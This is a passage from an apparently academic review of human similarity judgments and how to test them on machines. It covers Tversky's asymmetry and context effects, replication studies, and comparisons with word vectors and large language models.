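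Brainard raises two further concerns. Bujack and colleagues made the plausible but untested assumption that greys lie along a shortest path in colour space. They also combined many people's answers before fitting the models, and Brainard leaves open whether the combined answers could seem non-Riemannian even if each person's colour space were Riemannian.

In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025), Stark, Turton and Bujack extended the test to two lines of colours, one from green to pink and one from blue to orange. They chose lines on which two standard colour-difference formulas and earlier experiments on constant hue roughly agreed about the shortest path. Each of the 755 participants saw 60 sets of three colours and chose which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. For a given gap between the two differences, accuracy fell as the differences grew. Models with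 a flattening curve also predicted choices better on both lines.

The curves for the two lines had different shapes, and a curve fitted to one line predicted choices on the other less well. A single correction for large distances would therefore not work everywhere, and diminishing returns could change the order of two colour differences from different parts of the space. Stark and colleagues kept the amount of noise the same throughout, so increasing noise could still explain at least part of the effect.

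Small differences seem to behave more regularly. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* reports that just-noticeable colour differences fit a locally Euclidean metric. But the number of just-noticeable steps between two things doesn't always predict how different they look, and this also applies outside colour. Griffin and Mylonas (2019), in *Categorical colour geometry*, mention patterns that people judged equally different from perfect regularity and complete randomness. These patterns were 11.1 just-noticeable steps from regularity but only 5.4 from randomness.

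Griffin and Mylonas also note that two standard formulas for colour difference, from 1994 and 2000, don't always satisfy the triangle inequality. A researcher who uses either formula in place of human judgments could therefore find violations that come from the formula, not from people. Stark and colleagues used the 2000 formula to space their colours and measure the differences, but some of their models also estimated the perceived spacing from people's choices.

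Multidimensional scaling can represent diminishing returns without breaking any metric axiom. If people's judgments put three greys at distances of 1, 1 and 1.41, the fitted points form a right-angled triangle, which needs two dimensions even though the greys form a single series from dark to light. If a neural network represented the same greys as evenly spaced points on a straight line, its distances would be 1, 1 and 2. The two outer greys would be the least alike in both cases, but no isometry could map one set of points onto the other.

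## Testing whether similarity depends on context

When similarity depends on direction or violates the triangle inequality, a researcher still has one number for each ordered pair of items and can check whether another system has the same numbers. If similarity depends on context, the dissimilarity of Austria and Sweden becomes *d(a,b | C)*, where *C* is the set of items people are considering. Each set can produce a different table of numbers, so there is no longer a single table to match. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) point out in *Similarity in Context* that multidimensional scaling can't construct a legitimate space without stable similarities.

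### The diagnosticity hypothesis

Tversky explains context effects through *f*, the part of his contrast model that measures how salient features are. Part of a feature's salience comes from its intensity, such as the brightness of a light, and stays much the same across contexts. The rest comes from its diagnostic value, which is how useful the feature is for sorting the items under consideration. Being real has no diagnostic value in a set of actual animals, because they all share it, but it becomes useful when the set also includes a centaur and a mermaid.

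According to the diagnosticity hypothesis, people sort a set of items into clusters, and the features that define the clusters become more salient. In the contrast model, if a feature's salience rises by δ, the similarity of two items that share it rises by θδ. Their similarity falls by αδ if only the subject has the feature, and by βδ if only the referent has it. Adding or replacing one item can therefore change the similarity of two others by changing the clusters.

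Tversky tested this by asking people to sort drawings of four faces into two pairs. One face was neutral, one frowned, one smiled, and the fourth either smiled or frowned. When the fourth face smiled, people usually paired the two smiling faces, which left the neutral face with the frowning one. When it frowned, people usually paired the neutral face with the smiling one. Two other groups of 50 people then chose which of the remaining three faces was most similar to the neutral one.

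Tversky repeated the test with 20 matched pairs of country sets. In one pair, Austria, Sweden and Hungary appeared with either Poland or Norway. Sixty per cent of people grouped Austria with Sweden when the set included Poland, and 96 per cent grouped it with Hungary when the set included Norway. Two other groups of 35 people chose the country most similar to Austria.

| Target | Odd option | Chose frowning face / Sweden | Chose smiling face / Hungary | Chose odd option |
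|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | Second smiling face | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Neutral face | Second frowning face | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| Austria | Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Austria | Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

In both cases, people's choices followed the grouping. The average shift over the 20 matched country sets was 9 percentage points (*t*(19) = 3.65, p < 0.01). The Austrian set, the best-known example, shifted much more, by 35 points for Sweden and 24 for Hungary. When Tversky and Gati (1978) repeated the test in *Studies of Similarity*, they had people rank the three options instead of choosing one. First-place rankings shifted by 11 points on average, but in the Austrian set they shifted by only 3 points for Sweden and 15 for Hungary.

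### The extension effect

The hypothesis also predicts that two items will seem more alike if the set becomes more varied. In a list of European countries, being European has no diagnostic value, but it gains some when American countries are added. Tversky calls this the extension effect.

Lennart Sjöberg found that string instruments seemed more similar to one another when the set also included a clarinet. But people tend to give about the same average rating whatever they are judging, so they may have raised their ratings for pairs of string instruments to balance the low ratings for pairs with the clarinet. Tversky and Gati later avoided this problem by using only pairs of neighbouring countries from the same continent. Some groups used a 20-point scale to rate eight European pairs or eight American pairs, while others used it to rate four of each.

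The average similarity was 0.57 points higher in the mixed lists (*t*(15) = 2.11, p < 0.05), and 11 of the 16 pairs moved in the predicted direction. However, almost all the increase came from the American pairs, which rose by an average of 1.0 points, compared with 0.14 for the European pairs. A single group of 30 to 36 people gave all the ratings for the American-only list. If that group happened to give low ratings, it could have produced most of the effect, and a significance test that treats the 16 pairs as independent would not detect this. A better design would have the same people rate the pairs in both kinds of list and would vary the order of the lists.

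### Similarity and difference judgments

Asking about difference instead of similarity can also change the result. For ratings, though, "more similar" and "less different" mean nearly the same thing. When Tversky collected ratings of similarity and difference for 21 pairs of countries, the correlation between them was −0.98.

When people chose between pairs, he found that their judgments of similarity and difference were not exact opposites. Each of his 20 sets contained a well-known pair of countries and a less familiar pair. One group of 30 people chose the more similar pair in each set, and another group of 30 chose the more different pair. If the judgments were opposites, the percentages choosing the well-known pair should add up to 100. On average, 59.1 per cent chose it as more similar and 54.4 per cent as more different, for a total of 113.5 (*t*(59) = 3.27, p < 0.01). For example,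 67 per cent of the first group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and 70 per cent of the second group chose them as the more different pair.

Tversky's explanation is that people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. Suppose a well-known pair has 6 shared and 6 distinctive features, and an obscure pair has 2 shared and 3 distinctive ones. If shared features count double for similarity and half for difference, the scores are

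- similarity: 2 × 6 − 6 = 6 for the well-known pair, and 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 for the obscure pair
- difference: 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the well-known pair, and 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 for the obscure pair

The well-known pair gets the higher score both times, but there may be a simpler explanation. The total would also be 113.5 if 13.5 per cent of people picked the countries they knew more about, whatever the question, and everyone else answered consistently. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by using unfamiliar drawings that differ in their number of features but that people know equally little about.

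### Whether the odd option only takes choices

The diagnosticity results have a similar problem. When Norway is an option, it might take choices from Sweden, because people who think Austria is like a Scandinavian country have two to choose from. Sweden's share would then fall even if its perceived similarity to Austria had not changed. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, call this a substitution effect and credit the objection to Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995).

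Substitution could explain up to 26 points of the 35-point shift. Suppose everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, and everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary. Sweden would then have had 14 + 26 = 40 per cent in the set with Norway and 49 per cent in the set with Poland, a difference of 9 points, or about three people in a group of 35. The table shows the same correction for the faces and for two other examples from Tversky and Gati, one about which country is most like Portugal and Spain and one about which is most like Israel.

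| Target | Shift in choices (points) | Smallest shift after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | 32 | 24 |
| Austria | 35 | 9 |
| Portugal and Spain | 27 | 13 |
| Israel | 13 | −17 |

The correction assumes the most substitution possible, so the true shifts could be larger. A negative number means only that substitution could account for the whole effect. The faces provide the strongest evidence, because a large shift remains even under this assumption.

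Rankings give a more direct test because they show whether someone who ranks Norway first puts Sweden above Hungary. A real change in similarity should alter that order, but substitution doesn't. Tversky and Gati collected rankings but analysed only which country came first, so their analysis doesn't rule out substitution.

Evers and Lakens ran four preregistered studies with about 200 to 250 people each. Participants chose the most similar option and then ranked all three. The table shows shifts in percentage points, with positive numbers for shifts in the direction Tversky predicted. The first option is the frowning face or the equivalent country, and the second is the smiling face or the equivalent country.

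| Study | Choices of first option | Choices of second option | First ranked above second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Dutch students | −6.3 | 0.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces, US online workers | 13.8 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| Countries, Dutch students | 5.6 | 9.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries, US online workers | 1.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Across the four studies, the effect on choices was small but significant (*d* = 0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.43). The effect on rankings was smaller and not significant (*d* = 0.09, from −0.07 to 0.25). For countries, substitution therefore seems to explain most of what Tversky found, although the interval for rankings is still consistent with a small effect.

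Only the American study of faces showed a clear shift in the rankings. Evers and Lakens suggest that this result could be a false positive, or that diagnosticity might work only when people can see the relevant features. But the Dutch students saw the same faces and grouped them as expected, and their rankings did not shift, so visible features can't be enough by themselves.

### The attraction effect

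In *Context effects in similarity judgments* (2022), Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues argue that the diagnosticity effect is hard to replicate because it competes with an effect in the opposite direction. They had 210 people choose which of three spirals was most similar to a target. Two differed equally from the target, one smaller and one larger. The third, the distractor, differed from the target in the same direction as one of them.

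When the distractor was close in size to the option on its side, people chose that option less often than the one on the other side, as in Tversky's experiments. When the distractor was clearly further from the target, they chose the option on its side more often, which the researchers call an attraction effect. A second experiment with line lengths found the same change when the distractor was longer than the target, but not when it was shorter. Substitution can't explain the attraction effect, because under substitution a similar option can only take choices away.

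If the two effects cancel out, the average shift across a mix of country trials could be near zero even though context matters in most of them. The shifts in individual trials should then vary more than chance would predict. In Evers and Lakens's ranking data, the shifts for different country sets had standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.5 points. With about 100 people in each group, sampling error alone would produce roughly that much variation, so those rankings show little sign of strong opposing effects.

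The attraction effect could also come from the act of choosing rather than from a change in similarity. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood and colleagues (2013) found that attraction and two other context effects known from consumer choice all occur in a single perceptual decision task. The spiral and line experiments also used choices. However, Yearsley and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Choplin and Hummel that found attraction in similarity ratings, so choosing may not be the whole explanation. Collecting ratings or full rankings alongside choices would help test whether similarity itself changes.

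Some context effects seem to arise within a single comparison. Goldstone and colleagues report reliable cycles, in which people judge a target to be more similar to *A* than to *B*, more similar to *B* than to *C*, and more similar to *C* than to *A*. No fixed similarities to the target can produce this pattern, because they would have to satisfy

*s(t,A)* > *s(t,B)* > *s(t,C)* > *s(t,A)*

Changing the link function doesn't remove a cycle, since the order itself is inconsistent. Researchers should look for cycles within each person's answers, because pooled answers can form a cycle even when each person is consistent. For example, if a third of people rank the items *A*, *B*, *C*, a third *B*, *C*, *A* and a third *C*, *A*, *B*, then two-thirds prefer *A* to *B*, two-thirds *B* to *C* and two-thirds *C* to *A*.

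### Goodman's argument and the reply

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity is an empty notion until someone says in what respects two things are alike. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) gives the example of Mary saying that John is similar to Bill. We may not know what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players. The remark about chess then provides all the information, and "is similar to" was, in Goodman's words, "little more than a blank to be filled".

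Goodman's argument rests on the fact that any two things share arbitrarily many properties. Suppose there are only four things in the world, and we treat membership in each possible group of them as a property. There are 2⁴ = 16 groups. For any two of the things, 4 groups contain both and 8 contain only one, so every pair is equally similar if all properties count equally. Differences in similarity appear only when some properties count more than others, and Goodman argues that we then need to explain where those weights come from.

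A structuralist may want to identify experiences by their similarities. But if the researcher chooses the respects in which experiences are compared, the resulting structure partly reflects that choice. The structuralist could specify a respect, such as hue, but would then have to argue that it belongs to the experience.

Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible, but argue that the process of comparison determines in systematic ways the respects in which things are compared. They cite a 1982 study by Lawrence Barsalou in which people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when the context was pets than when no context was given. The context made certain properties relevant, some of which the two animals shared. In another study they cite, an experimenter showed children an object and either asked for "another one" or gave it a made-up name and asked for "another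 wug". When the object was named, children relied more on shape and less on size or texture.

They also asked people to describe the features that pairs of drawings shared and those that differed. As Goldstone describes in a later chapter, some drawings were ambiguous, and people tended to interpret them to suit the drawing they were paired with. So the features people see can depend on the comparison.

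Tversky and Gati give Goodman much the same reply. They argue that similarity varies lawfully, so a theory should describe how it changes with context. This answers the charge that similarity is empty, but it doesn't give the structuralist a single pattern. If people interpret an ambiguous drawing *B* one way next to *A* and another way next to *C*, the table's entries for *A*–*B* and *B*–*C* are based on different interpretations of *B*.

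### Fixing the context

A researcher can keep the context constant by showing everyone the full range of items beforehand, using the same wording throughout and presenting the pairs in random order. The researcher would then conclude only that a person and a machine match for these colours, shown in this way, with this question.

Trial order matters because earlier trials are part of the context. In *Context Effects on Human Judgments of Similarity* (2019), people judged two words to be more similar after a judgment that brought a relevant relationship to mind. Randomising the order for each person doesn't remove such effects, but it stops them from favouring the same pairs for everyone. For a language model, the rest of the prompt is also part of the context.

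The method of collecting judgments also affects the context. In triadic comparison, the third item changes from trial to trial. Fitting one space to all the answers assumes that the third item doesn't affect how similar the other two seem. Rating one pair at a time removes the third item, although people can still compare each pair with earlier ones.

### Measuring the drift

Researchers can test how much context matters by putting the same items into different sets. For example, some participants could see a group of orange shades among reds, while others see the same shades among yellows. The researchers would then compare the two groups of participants only on the dissimilarities among the orange shades.

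Suppose the average squared difference between the two tables is 0.9. Some of this is noise, so the researcher should also compare tables from two groups of the same size who judged the oranges in the same set. If their average squared difference is 0.5, context accounts for about 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, or a typical change of √0.4 ≈ 0.63 rating points.

Part of this drift might come from how people use the scale. If they spread their ratings more widely in one set, all the dissimilarities could grow by the same factor. The researcher should therefore fit a straight line that predicts one table from the other and see how much drift remains. Under the diagnosticity hypothesis, some pairs should become more similar relative to others.

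The amount that people's own judgments differ between contexts gives a benchmark for machines. If a machine differs from people by less than that, the remaining misfit is hard to interpret. Tversky and Gati describe their context effects as relatively small. They say that models which ignore context may still be good first approximations, just as surveyors can use plane geometry for short distances although the earth is round.

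Even small changes in human judgments could matter for a machine trained on them. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) collected human similarity judgments of medical images and household items in different contexts, then trained computer vision models on them (*Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*). The models' performance differed widely between contexts. They also warn that performance alone may be a poor measure of how closely a model's representations match people's.

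### Matching a family of tables

If the drift is too large to ignore, the researcher can treat it as part of the structure. Instead of one table, each system has a family of tables, with one for each context. Two systems then have the same structure if a single pairing *f* of the items preserves every dissimilarity in every context:

*d′(f(a), f(b) | f(C))* = *d(a,b | C)*

Here *f(C)* is the set of items paired with those in *C*. This is stricter than matching one table, because the same pairing must work in every context.

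With two contexts, the total misfit separates into a part for the average and a part for the change. Let *H*₁ and *H*₂ be the human tables for the core items, *M*₁ and *M*₂ the machine's, and *H̄* and *M̄* the averages of each system's two tables. Then

‖*H*₁ − *M*₁‖² + ‖*H*₂ − *M*₂‖² = 2‖*H̄* − *M̄*‖² + ½‖(*H*₁ − *H*₂) − (*M*₁ − *M*₂)‖²

Suppose people rate a pair's dissimilarity at 4 in one context and 6 in the other. A machine that always gives 5 matches the average but has a misfit of 1 + 1 = 2. A machine that gives 6 and then 4 also matches the average, but its misfit is 4 + 4 = 8 because its ratings change in the wrong direction. If a machine's table is the same in both contexts, the second term is ½‖*H*₁ − *H*₂‖² for any one-to-one pairing of the core items. As with the misfit from asymmetry, such a machine's total misfit cannot be lower than this.

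A family of tables requires much more data than a single table, and with enough items there are far too many possible contexts to test. The researcher therefore needs a rule that predicts how similarity changes. Yearsley and colleagues propose one that uses only the ordinary similarities between pairs and two weights, α and β, which are different from those in the contrast model. For an option *A*, a target *T* and one context item *C*, it is

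*s(A,T; C)* = *s(A,T)* + α*s(C,A)s(A,T)* − β*s(A,C)s(C,T)*

The second term represents the context item helping people focus on the comparison, and the third represents it distracting them. If similarity is symmetric, the change due to context simplifies to

*s(A,C)*[α*s(A,T)* − β*s(C,T)*]

When the weights are equal, a context item *C* raises the similarity of *A* to the target *T* if *A* is more like *T* than *C* is, and lowers it if *C* is more like *T*. For example, suppose α = β = 1, *s(A,T)* = 0.5 and *s(A,C)* = 0.8. The similarity of *A* to *T* rises to 0.66 if *s(C,T)* is 0.3, and falls to 0.34 if *s(C,T)* is 0.7. The change is close to zero when *C* has little in common with *A*.

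The rule fitted the spiral and line data much better than the same model with α and β set to zero. But in that simpler model, a new option takes choices from the others in proportion to their shares, so the model can't produce even ordinary substitution. A fairer test would compare the rule with a model that allows substitution but keeps similarity fixed.

If the rule holds, matching a family becomes much easier. A researcher would match one table of basic similarities and then check whether the machine's similarities change with context according to the same two weights. The check should use contexts that weren't used to estimate the weights. A machine could match the basic table and still fail this check, for instance if people's judgments show attraction and the machine's don't.

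## Running the same tests on a machine

To get similarity data from a machine, a researcher can measure distances between its internal states or ask it how similar two things are. The distances usually obey the metric axioms because the researcher's formula guarantees it. The machine's answers need not obey them. A language model works out each answer separately, so it could rate North Korea's similarity to China at 14 out of 20 and China's similarity to North Korea at 12.

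Tversky's evidence consists of human similarity judgments. Comparing these with a machine's internal distances changes both the system and the kind of data, and either change could cause a mismatch.

### Pairing like with like

Researchers often compare human similarity judgments with similarities calculated from language models' internal states. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) does this with human ratings of 999 word pairs and over 450,000 human odd-one-out choices. This method gives each pair one fixed number, which can't change with the direction of the question or the third item in a triplet. Any such change in the human data therefore counts as error, even if the model's answers to the same questions would have changed in the same way.

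Distances between a model's internal states can also rank sentence pairs in the opposite order from people. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) reports a test with two kinds of pairs. Some had the same grammar but opposite meanings, like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". Others had the same meaning but different grammar, like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by the dog". People judged the pairs with the same meaning more similar, but in all four models tested, the cosine between internal states was higher for the pairs with opposite meanings. The models might still have agreed with people if asked to compare the sentences, because the cosine uses every dimension of the internal state and an answer may depend on only a few of them.

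A researcher can make a fairer comparison in two ways. One is to ask people and the machine the same questions and compare their judgments. The other is to use the same formula to measure distances between patterns of human brain activity and distances between the machine's internal states, then compare the two sets. If that formula guarantees the metric axioms, neither set of distances can violate them, so only the comparison of judgments can show whether the machine shares the violations Tversky described.

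### Word vectors and word association

Early tests on machines used word vectors, which are lists of numbers, one per word, that a program learns from text so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths, 2017) compared two popular kinds, Word2Vec and GloVe, with human word associations. It extended a 2007 analysis by one of the same researchers, which found that an older model, latent semantic analysis, could not reproduce the asymmetries and triangle violations in these data.

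The human data came from 6,000 people, who each saw cue words and wrote down the first word that came to mind. The share of people who answer *b* to the cue *a* is the conditional probability *p(b|a)*. For more than 85 per cent of associated pairs, the probability in one direction was at least ten times the probability in the other. Associations also break a version of the triangle inequality. "Asteroid" is strongly associated with "belt", and "belt" with "buckle", but "asteroid" and "buckle" are barely associated.

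The cosine between two word vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't reproduce the asymmetries in human judgments. It also limits how dissimilar *a* and *c* can be when both are similar to *b*, because the angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality. If the cosines for *a*–*b* and *b*–*c* are both 0.8, the cosine for *a*–*c* must be at least 0.28.

Nematzadeh and colleagues therefore also calculated a directed quantity from the vectors:

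*p(b|a)* = e^(*a·b*) / *Z(a)*, where *Z(a)* = Σ e^(*a·w*)

Here *a·b* is the inner product of the two vectors, and the sum runs over every word *w* in the vocabulary. To see how well this captured the asymmetries, they calculated the ratio *p(b|a)*/*p(a|b)* for 7,096 pairs and correlated it with the same ratio in the human data.

| Model | Training text | Correlation of asymmetries |
|---|---|---|
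| Word2Vec (skip-gram version) | 8 million words | 0.01 |
| Word2Vec (skip-gram version) | 3.9 billion words | 0.19 |
| GloVe | 8 million words | 0.32 |
| GloVe | 6 billion words | 0.48 |
| Topic model | 8 million words | 0.49 |

The topic model represents words by the subjects they tend to occur with, not as points in a space. It performed as well as the best vectors with far less text. It also reproduced the triangle violations, as did simple counts of how often words occur near each other. The vectors did not, even with the directed formula. With the vectors, whenever the pairs *a*–*b* and *b*–*c* were strongly associated, *a*–*c* was too.

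The directed formula can produce only a simple kind of asymmetry. Since *a·b* equals *b·a*, it cancels out of the ratio:

*p(b|a)* / *p(a|b)* = *Z(b)* / *Z(a)*

If *Z(a)* is 100 and *Z(b)* is 400, *b* is four times as likely given *a* as *a* is given *b*. All the asymmetry comes from *Z*, which is one number per word. Tversky's contrast model works similarly, since its asymmetry depends on the difference in salience between the two items. The formula also implies that the ratio for *a* and *c* equals the ratio for *a* and *b* multiplied by the ratio for *b* and *c*. If human ratios don't multiply this way, no vectors can reproduce them through this formula.

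Word association also differs from similarity judgment. A word may come to mind often just because it is common, which can make associations asymmetric even if the two words seem equally similar in both directions.

Language models can now do the free association task, so their answers can be compared directly with people's. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) provides a dataset of model answers. As *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, three models each gave three associations to more than 10,000 cues, with 100 repetitions per cue. A comparable human dataset has about 100 participants per cue, so a researcher could calculate the asymmetry ratios for both and correlate them. But 100 repetitions from one model are not equivalent to answers from 100 people. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations*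 (2026) cites earlier work in which models' associations were less varied than human ones. If a model nearly always gives the same few words, many associations will never appear in one direction, and their ratios will be zero or undefined.

### Analogies between words

People also violate the axioms when they judge how similar two relations are. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* reports results for 500 comparisons, each made in both orders. Order had a significant effect on 77 of them, compared with 25 expected by chance. The earlier example, "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run", had an average rating of 4.76 out of 7 in one order and 2.36 in the other.

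A second experiment used 12 sets of three relations, such as "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". A nurse cares for a patient as a mother cares for a baby, and a baby grows up as a tadpole does, but nurses and patients have little in common with frogs and tadpoles. On average, people rated the similarity of the first and second relations at 5.44, the second and third at 5.43, and the first and third at 2.99. Subtracting each rating from 7 gives a dissimilarity of 4.01 between the first and third relations, which violates the triangle inequality because the other two dissimilarities add up to only 3.13. As with other ratings, adding a constant to every dissimilarity removes the violation, and here the constant is 0.88.

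The researchers represented each relation by the difference between its two word vectors and measured similarity by the cosine between these differences. Neither Word2Vec nor GloVe showed a significant difference between the good and the bad analogies. The metric axioms can't fully explain this result, because the first and third relations could have been further apart than the other pairs without violating the triangle inequality. Symmetry is a firmer limit, since no amount of training can make a cosine depend on the order in which two relations are compared.

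### Concepts as sets of points

A machine can have ordinary distances between its internal states and still produce directed similarities if each concept is a set of points. Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, asked ChatGPT for 50 phrases describing each country and converted each phrase to a vector using BERT, an earlier language model. They then measured the distance from country *X* to country *Y* by finding, for each phrase about *X*, the nearest phrase about *Y*, and taking the largest of these distances:

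*d(X,Y)* = max over *x* of [min over *y* of *d(x,y)*]

Suppose the phrases about a large country lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and those about a small country lie at 0 and 1. The distance from the large country to the small one is 4, because the phrase at 5 is 4 away from the nearest small-country phrase. The distance from the small country to the large one is 0, because both of its phrases have exact matches. The distance depends only on the subject's most distinctive phrase, so this is an extreme version of Tversky's focusing hypothesis.

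To test the rule, they had 200 people rate 167 pairs of countries in both orders. The rule's asymmetries matched the human ones better than those from the formula of Nematzadeh and colleagues. However, each pair had only about 11 ratings per order, so the human asymmetries are noisy. The result also depended on how they asked ChatGPT for the phrases. Phrases from asking for everything great about a country matched the asymmetries better, while those from asking for a general description matched the overall similarities better.

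The rule alone can't produce violations of the triangle inequality. From any phrase about *X*, one can go to the nearest phrase about *Y* and then to the nearest phrase about *Z*, so *d(X,Z)* can't exceed *d(X,Y)* + *d(Y,Z)*. Any violation in the model's predictions must come from how it converts vectors to similarities. For each set of three countries, Kaushik and Thompson calculated *s(x,y)* · *s(y,z)* − *s(x,z)*, which is positive when the multiplicative inequality fails. The model's values correlated with the human ones at 0.446, compared with 0.433 for the older formula and 0.351 for plain vectors. The paper describes negative values as violations, which contradicts its own derivation, so these correlations are more useful than its account of which sets violate the inequality.

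These results show that judgments based on points and distances can be asymmetric if the comparison follows a directed rule, but not that BERT or ChatGPT uses such a rule.

### Asking language models in both orders

In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on Tversky and Gati's 21 pairs of countries: Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 20, with the two orders in separate prompts. The researchers used three wordings and four temperatures (settings for how random a model's answers are), for a total of 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature.

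They counted a combination as human-like if the average rating was significantly higher when the less prominent country came first, and if there was no significant difference when both orders appeared in the same prompt. They report that nine of the 96 combinations qualified, although their table lists only eight.

| Wording | Human-like combinations in the table |
|---|---|
| "assess the degree to which *A* is similar to *B*" | Llama 2 13B (two temperatures), GPT-4 (one) |
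| "is *A* similar to *B*?" | Llama 3 8B (two) |
| "how similar are *A* and *B*?" | Mistral 7B (two), Llama 2 70B (one) |

This is weak evidence of human-like asymmetry. If no model had any order effect, about five of the 96 combinations would pass the first condition by chance. A Bonferroni correction would require p < 0.0005, but the smallest value in the table is 0.017. GPT-4 qualified at only one temperature, and Tversky's account doesn't explain why an asymmetry should appear at 0.5 but not at 0.001 or 1.0. Llama 3 8B is more consistent, since it qualified with the same wording at the two lowest temperatures.

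Three of the eight combinations used the wording "how similar are *A* and *B*?", which has no subject or referent. The focusing hypothesis predicts symmetry for that question, so an asymmetry there suggests that the order of the names mattered rather than their roles in the comparison.

The second condition is also doubtful. Uprety and colleagues assumed that most people would give the same rating if they saw both orders together, but Aguilar and Medin found an asymmetry when people judged both orders one after the other, and almost none when each person judged only one. The two Llama 3 models and GPT-4 gave identical ratings whenever both orders shared a prompt, so by Aguilar and Medin's findings they behaved unlike people.

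Aguilar and Medin's results also make the human benchmark uncertain, so a model with symmetric ratings could match most people better than one with strongly asymmetric ratings. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Separating position from role

Language models can show large order effects where people show no significant ones. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a different judgment task, in which researchers varied a profession and whether the man came first. Order had no significant effect on people's judgments, either alone or in interaction with profession, but both effects were large for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The interaction explained 28.5 per cent of the variance left over by the other factors for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 37.7 per cent for GPT-4o, compared with 0.2 per cent for people.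 Averaging over professions would hide how much order mattered for each one.

A similarity experiment therefore needs to vary which country is the subject independently of which country is named first. The next table shows four questions with invented ratings.

| Question | Subject | Named first | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is North Korea to China? | North Korea | North Korea | 14 |
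| How similar is China to North Korea? | China | China | 12 |
| Taking China as the standard, how similar is North Korea? | North Korea | China | 12 |
| Taking North Korea as the standard, how similar is China? | China | North Korea | 14 |

The whole difference comes from which country is named first. The average is 14 when North Korea comes first and 12 when China does, but it is 13 whichever country is the subject. The first two questions alone would have suggested a 2-point asymmetry in the direction Tversky predicted.

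The researcher should also use several versions of each wording and test whether the effect holds across them. They should reverse the scale too, because models may favour some numbers whatever the question. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30 and 17 per cent when there were 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. If a model's probabilities are available, the researcher can calculate its average rating instead of sampling answers. For example, a model that gives 12 with probability 0.6 and 14 with probability 0.4 has an average of 12.8. The average can reveal small asymmetries that disappear when the model always gives its most likely answer.

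### Changing the context

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, collected similarity ratings from six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, for all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Numbers can be similar in value, like 199 and 200, or in their digits, like 100 and 200. The researchers therefore predicted the ratings from both the difference between the numbers' logarithms and the edit distance, which is the fewest digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other.

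They then changed the context by marking the numbers with *int()* or *str()*, which programmers use for numbers and for strings of text. The table shows how much of the variance in the ratings each distance explained, averaged over the six models.

| Context | Value alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| *int()* | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| *str()* | 41% | 31% | 62% |

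Context changed the judgments, but it did not completely remove either kind of similarity. This result is closer to Goodman's point about respects than to Tversky's diagnosticity effect, because the marking indicates the respect in which to compare the numbers. To test for diagnosticity, a researcher would keep the instructions fixed and change which other items appear in the prompt. A model can begin each prompt without any memory of earlier ones, so the same model can judge both sets of items, which avoids the problem of comparing different groups of people. The researcher would still need to vary the order of the options and collect full rankings to rule out substitution.

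Marjieh and colleagues asked for ratings of every pair in both orders but averaged the two before their analysis, so the published tables can't show whether the ratings were asymmetric. With the unaveraged ratings, a researcher could calculate the size of the skew-symmetric part for each model. The main ratings came from one run at a temperature of zero, which leaves little random error, but an item's position in the prompt could still produce an asymmetry.

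The numbers would also suit a test of the triangle inequality. The numbers 100 and 200 have similar digits, and 200 and 199 are close in value, but 100 and 199 are not very similar in either way. If a model adds the distance in digits to the distance in value, its judgments will satisfy the inequality, because a weighted sum of two distances is also a distance. If it judges each pair by whichever of the two makes the pair seem closer, as people may do with Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, it could violate the inequality.

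In the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also looked for the two distances inside the network. They trained a linear formula to predict each distance from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, just before it answers. That state depends on both numbers and their order, so it is part of the process of comparing them. The formula does not measure the distance between separate states for the two numbers, and nothing in the network forces its predictions to be symmetric.

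### Directed quantities inside a network

The similarity scores that some systems compute need not satisfy the metric axioms. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 20 results from programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Thirteen came from programs whose scores violated at least one axiom, and the best of these reached 93.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.7 per cent for the best fully metric program. The non-metric programs were mostly newer and several used extra information, so the violations may not explain their higher accuracy. In one program, the score for a pair also depended on similar images in the training data, so the triangle inequality could fail.

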